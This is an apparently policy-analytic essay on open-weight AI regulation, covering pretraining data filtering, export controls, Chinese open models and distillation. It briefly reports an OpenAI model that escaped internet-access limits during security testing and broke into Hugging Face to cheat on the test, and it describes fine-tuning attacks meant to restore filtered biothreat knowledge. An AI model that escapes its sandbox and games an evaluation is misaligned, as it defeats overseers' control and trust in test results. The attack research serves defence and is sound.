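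The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. They used a keyword search to flag suspicious documents. In one version they discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the main training set. In another they also had a small classifier review flagged documents in the final stage of training, to keep the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

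The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The protection has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a person or search tool gave it, and no defense the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. The models were small, and the team measured their knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. Partial filtering may also achieve little. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss, whose developers had roughly halved the biology-related data in its training, did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini.

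Howard's statement is still literally true, because filtering does not *ensure* safety. But Thierer's conclusion that policy should concentrate on uses doesn't follow from it. A developer can make some misuse much harder before release, at little cost, and nobody can do the same for copies already in circulation. Thierer could welcome filtering as a voluntary standard. He would then disagree with someone like Harris about whether to require it, and he would need a reason to oppose the requirement other than the impossibility of making models safer.

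Filtering is probably less useful in cybersecurity. A model can be an excellent general assistant without any information about dangerous pathogens, but one that can't recognize flaws in code is bad at programming and useless to people who defend networks.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Those defenders gave Thierer's side its best recent example. In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing security testing got past limits on its internet access and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. The consultant Brian Williamson writes in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Hugging Face first turned to commercial frontier models for help, but their safety guardrails blocked the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers.

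Williamson writes that the open model defused the danger, though when he gives specifics, he describes Hugging Face using it to investigate the attack. The company needed a model that would handle hostile code without refusing, and it could get one immediately because the weights were public. The open model helped with an attack that came from a closed one. Thierer had described a different benefit, that openness exposes flaws in open systems. Restricting open weights would not have prevented the break-in, and might have left Hugging Face less able to respond.

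The incident also weakens the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Kapoor and colleagues relied on that assumption when they estimated cyber risk as low in 2024, and they stated it openly, as their sixth step requires. AI models can now break into a real company's systems, and an open model with that ability would be available to criminals on the same terms as to Hugging Face. A closed developer could offer a version with fewer guardrails only to verified defenders, but a company would need to arrange that access before it was attacked.

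## His reply on proliferation: restrictions at home do not stop models abroad

Hugging Face investigated the break-in with a Chinese model, and no American law could have stopped that model's developer from publishing it. Thierer's national security argument is about models like this. His 2024 filing does not number the steps, but they run as follows:

1. American rules bind American developers, not foreign ones.
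2. Other governments are funding powerful open models of their own.
3. A restriction in the United States would therefore hold back American developers without making such models scarce.
4. A country's security depends on the strength of its technology base, so the restriction would leave the United States less safe.

Thierer writes that the "most dangerous myth in the field of AI policy" is that the United States can dictate what happens elsewhere. He warns of "global innovation arbitrage", in which developers and investors move to whichever country treats them best. He grants that Washington has considerable leverage over some countries and can enlist others to apply pressure. But he sees no way for it to set AI policy for the world, short of extreme measures like armed intervention.

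The fourth step is not enough to justify open American models. A strong technology base can consist of closed models, which the United States would still have if it banned open weights. Publishing weights also gives adversaries the same capability. Thierer needs a further reason for openness, and those in his filing are mostly economic.

### The Falcon example

Meta released Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on July 18, 2023. Fifty days later, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-supported research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which was about two and a half times as large. Thierer called this "astonishing" and a wake-up call for American policymakers, though he added that the United Arab Emirates is not an adversary and that there was no need to panic.

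The example shows another government paying for a large open model, but it is much weaker evidence of who was ahead, because parameter count is a poor measure of capability. Llama 3 8B, for instance, later outperformed Llama 2 despite being far smaller. Thierer partly concedes this when he says that America lost its lead "at least based on the largest model".

Falcon also complicates the claim that American policy cannot reach foreign developers. The institute trained it on Amazon's cloud service, with chips designed in the United States. The US government could therefore have made the model harder to train, even though it could not have forbidden the Emiratis to publish the weights.

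### Why he thinks global controls would fail

Thierer had made a longer version of the argument in his June 2023 study of existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. He was answering people who wanted worldwide controls on AI. One proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called that March for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thierer thought most governments would refuse such controls, because none would give up a capability its rivals were building. Governments were spending more on AI instead. Britain had just announced £900 million for AI computing, and nobody knew how much governments were spending in secret.

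He expected controls on computing power to fail too. Inspectors can look for uranium and centrifuges because they are scarce and have few uses, but data and computing power are easy to get and have many legitimate uses. He added that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. Countries can also break treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale.

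Thierer's point about hardware is out of date. His source is from 2016, and training a frontier model now takes billions of dollars and a great many specialized chips. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Thierer is still right about running small models that someone else has trained, which people routinely do at home.

The argument about treaties is also weaker for open weights than for weapons. By a count that Hedlin cites, American developers produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and French and British developers one each, so an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would cover most of them. Cheating would also be easier to notice, because a company that posts weights breaks the agreement in public, while a weapons program can stay hidden for years. Someone could still leak weights anonymously,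 and getting the two governments to agree at all may be the harder part.

Thierer proposes constant communication between governments, informal norms, and "minilateral" arrangements among small groups of countries instead of a global regulator. He wants many bodies to share the work, as they do in running the internet, with help from AI developers. He also thinks the United States should match its adversaries' capabilities. An understanding with China about when to publish weights would fit this program fairly well. Hedlin thinks one would be easier to reach if both countries had frontier open models, because each side would be giving up something comparable.

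### The comparison with encryption

The study also discusses Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who has considered worldwide surveillance to stop people from building catastrophic technologies. Thierer says this recalls a 1990s proposal by American defense officials for mandatory backdoors in encrypted systems, which would have let the government read protected messages. The comparison is fair for real-time surveillance of every researcher, but it has little bearing on a rule against publishing weights, which officials could enforce without reading anyone's messages.

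The export controls of the same decade are a closer parallel. The United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to send it abroad. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread overseas anyway after its release in 1991, and American companies sold weakened versions of their products to foreigners, who could get strong encryption elsewhere. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

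Much of this also applies to open weights. Copies cross borders as soon as someone posts them, and a rule that binds only domestic companies helps their foreign rivals. But frontier models are harder to make than encryption software. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description, so there was no earlier stage at which a government could step in. A frontier model requires a data center full of chips that only a few companies can design or manufacture. Encryption also mostly protects its users, whereas a capable model can be used to attack as well as defend.

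### DeepSeek and the 2025 testimony

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivaled leading American ones at a lower cost, although people disputed the figures. Within two months, Alibaba, Tencent and the startup Manus had also released strong systems. On April 8, Thierer (2025) told a House science subcommittee that he was "stunned" at how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky not to have to worry yet about such a surprise.

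Thierer thought R1 showed that China understood AI's importance to its economy and military, and AI's power over culture and speech. R1 refuses to discuss topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, and he feared that countries adopting cheap Chinese systems would adopt these controls with them. This fear fills part of a gap in the 2024 filing by giving a reason for the United States to want foreigners to use American models, not merely to have good ones at home. The worry applies more to DeepSeek's app than to its weights, because people with the weights can try to train the censorship out.

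Thierer made eight requests of Congress. The first was to "embrace open source AI innovation and let it blossom globally", which is much warmer than the neutrality between open and closed models that he had urged on NTIA a year before. He also asked for competitive energy markets, more skilled immigration, balanced copyright and privacy rules, and a national framework to override or suspend almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. The rest concerned federal agencies' existing rules and resources, and free speech.

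Thierer told the subcommittee that "traditional containment strategies won't work", but he is more qualified in R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, where he writes that hardware controls "will still play a role, at least in the short term". They keep some obstacles in front of Chinese developers, though they may also speed up China's own chip industry. So he accepts that American policy can affect what foreigners build, at least for a while. He can still consistently oppose limits on American open-weight releases, because those limits, unlike chip controls, do not burden foreign developers. In 2024 he said that "nothing" American policymakers do to regulate open systems at home would limit other countries. The essay contradicts that statement only if the statement covers every kind of policy, and he sometimes argues as though it does.

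That July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which endorsed open models. Thierer said the United States had "turned an important corner", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Debate AI Strategy and the ‘Race’ for Global Leadership* (2025).

### Kimi K3 and the dispute of 2026

The government's next major move was against closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Open or Closed*, from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, says this was the first time Washington had put export controls on a frontier model itself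 instead of the chips it depends on. The models were offline for 18 days. Mark Dalton, Thierer's colleague at the R Street Institute, argued that this helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models without containing the capability.

On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even skeptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. Its coding ability, low cost and lack of guardrails delighted technologists and alarmed national security officials, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). By July 27, the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026).

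Technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. Anthropic did not sign it. The signers acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but warned that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and asked for public investment in computing and training data. The letter never mentions China, which is odd for a document about American leadership that appeared eight days after Kimi K3.

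In August, Thierer told a Washington Post publication that the country was in "the worst of all worlds". He listed arbitrary governance of AI, a Congress that had passed no guidance, 1,800 state bills and "an open source threat from China", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still* (2026). Later that month he joined the podcast on open models. According to the R Street Institute summary, the speakers discussed whether existing law and liability could handle AI harms without giving governments broad power over releases.

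These remarks leave unclear whether Thierer would restrict Chinese models. He mentions a threat but proposes no remedy. He comes closest to answering in a February 2025 essay opposing Senator Josh Hawley's bill to ban all trade in AI technology with China. The bill would have covered imports of Chinese models, and Thierer called it a "sweeping prohibition" that would backfire. But the reasons he quotes, that the ban would erode American firms' influence abroad and make the world rely on Chinese technology, apply mainly to its limits on exports. He could consistently oppose Hawley's bill and support a narrower rule, such as keeping Chinese models out of military systems or power grids, but his record does not show whether he does.

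### How far open models trail closed ones

The third step of Thierer's argument depends on foreign open models being good enough to replace any that America withholds. The British estimate of July 2026 put open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The skeptics rated Kimi K3, released that month, level with the best public models of early 2026, which implies a lag of several months in general ability too. The Washington Examiner piece called Kimi K3 the world's leading open-weight model, and Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

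China's lead in open models supports Thierer's argument more than anything in his filing does. As long as the best open model is Chinese, people could still download it if American ones were banned. But the argument is weaker when an American company is ahead. Suppose one were about to publish a model with a dangerous ability that Chinese developers would not match for another three months. Delaying the release would give defenders three months to repair their systems, even though the ability would eventually spread. Thierer tends to ask whether a restriction can stop a technology, and he doesn't consider the value of a delay.

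In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argue that the gap no longer offers much safety. In September an American developer found that the newest open model from Zhipu, the company behind the GLM series, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their own example implies a gap of about five months, which is within the British estimate, but an open model arriving after that delay can now build such tools.

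The case also lends some support to Thierer's argument. Zhipu built the model while on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The committees also describe breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Limits on American open weights would not have stopped Zhipu from building its model or prevented the bank breaches.

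### What American policy can still affect

The strongest evidence against Thierer's first premise is the committees' finding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The method is distillation, in which a developer asks one model a large number of questions and trains another on its answers. The committees report that major Chinese developers used networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American frontier models. If so, Washington can influence the supply of Chinese open models by making extraction harder or punishing it. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) starts from the same possibility. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), American AI companies want Washington to regulate Chinese distillation.

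This weakens the premise more than the conclusion. The Chinese companies copied closed American models, which they accessed through accounts, so the finding is no reason to restrict American open weights. It may even count against relying on closed models to keep capabilities at home. "Much" is also too vague to show how far behind China would be without distillation.

American companies also borrow from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. This was legal. The industry letter also defends distillation as a common technique and calls for targeted measures against unlawful extraction. Thierer could easily accept such measures, since his approach targets bad actors and an account holder who commits fraud is a clear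 example.

Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the places through which a developer has to pass. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate because few companies make them. Access to a hosted model is another. The June directive cut foreigners off from Mythos 5, but the government could do this only by a rule that cut Americans off too. Thierer would probably reply that DeepSeek and Zhipu made strong models despite the controls. That shows the controls did not stop them, but not how much better or sooner their models would have been with all the chips they wanted.

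The committees' recommendations are closer to Thierer's position than their alarm suggests. The first heading is "Build the American Alternative", and the committees found that the United States lacks an open model competitive on both price and performance. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. All these proposals support his view that America should compete in open models, but Hedlin's plan requires far more government spending and direction than Thierer's principles allow.

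### If China stops publishing

Thierer's second premise, that other states will keep backing open models, is less certain now than it was in 2024. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also asked for security and control in the same speech, and he thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, doubts that China's most powerful models will remain free to download. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and note that new Chinese licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

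If Chinese companies stopped publishing their model weights, America's open models might become the most capable that anyone could download. A U.S. restriction would then make such models scarcer, at least for a time, and Thierer could no longer answer that people would get them from China. He would have to argue that the models were worth their risks. The economic case for publishing them would also be stronger, since businesses that now build on Chinese weights would have fewer models to choose from.
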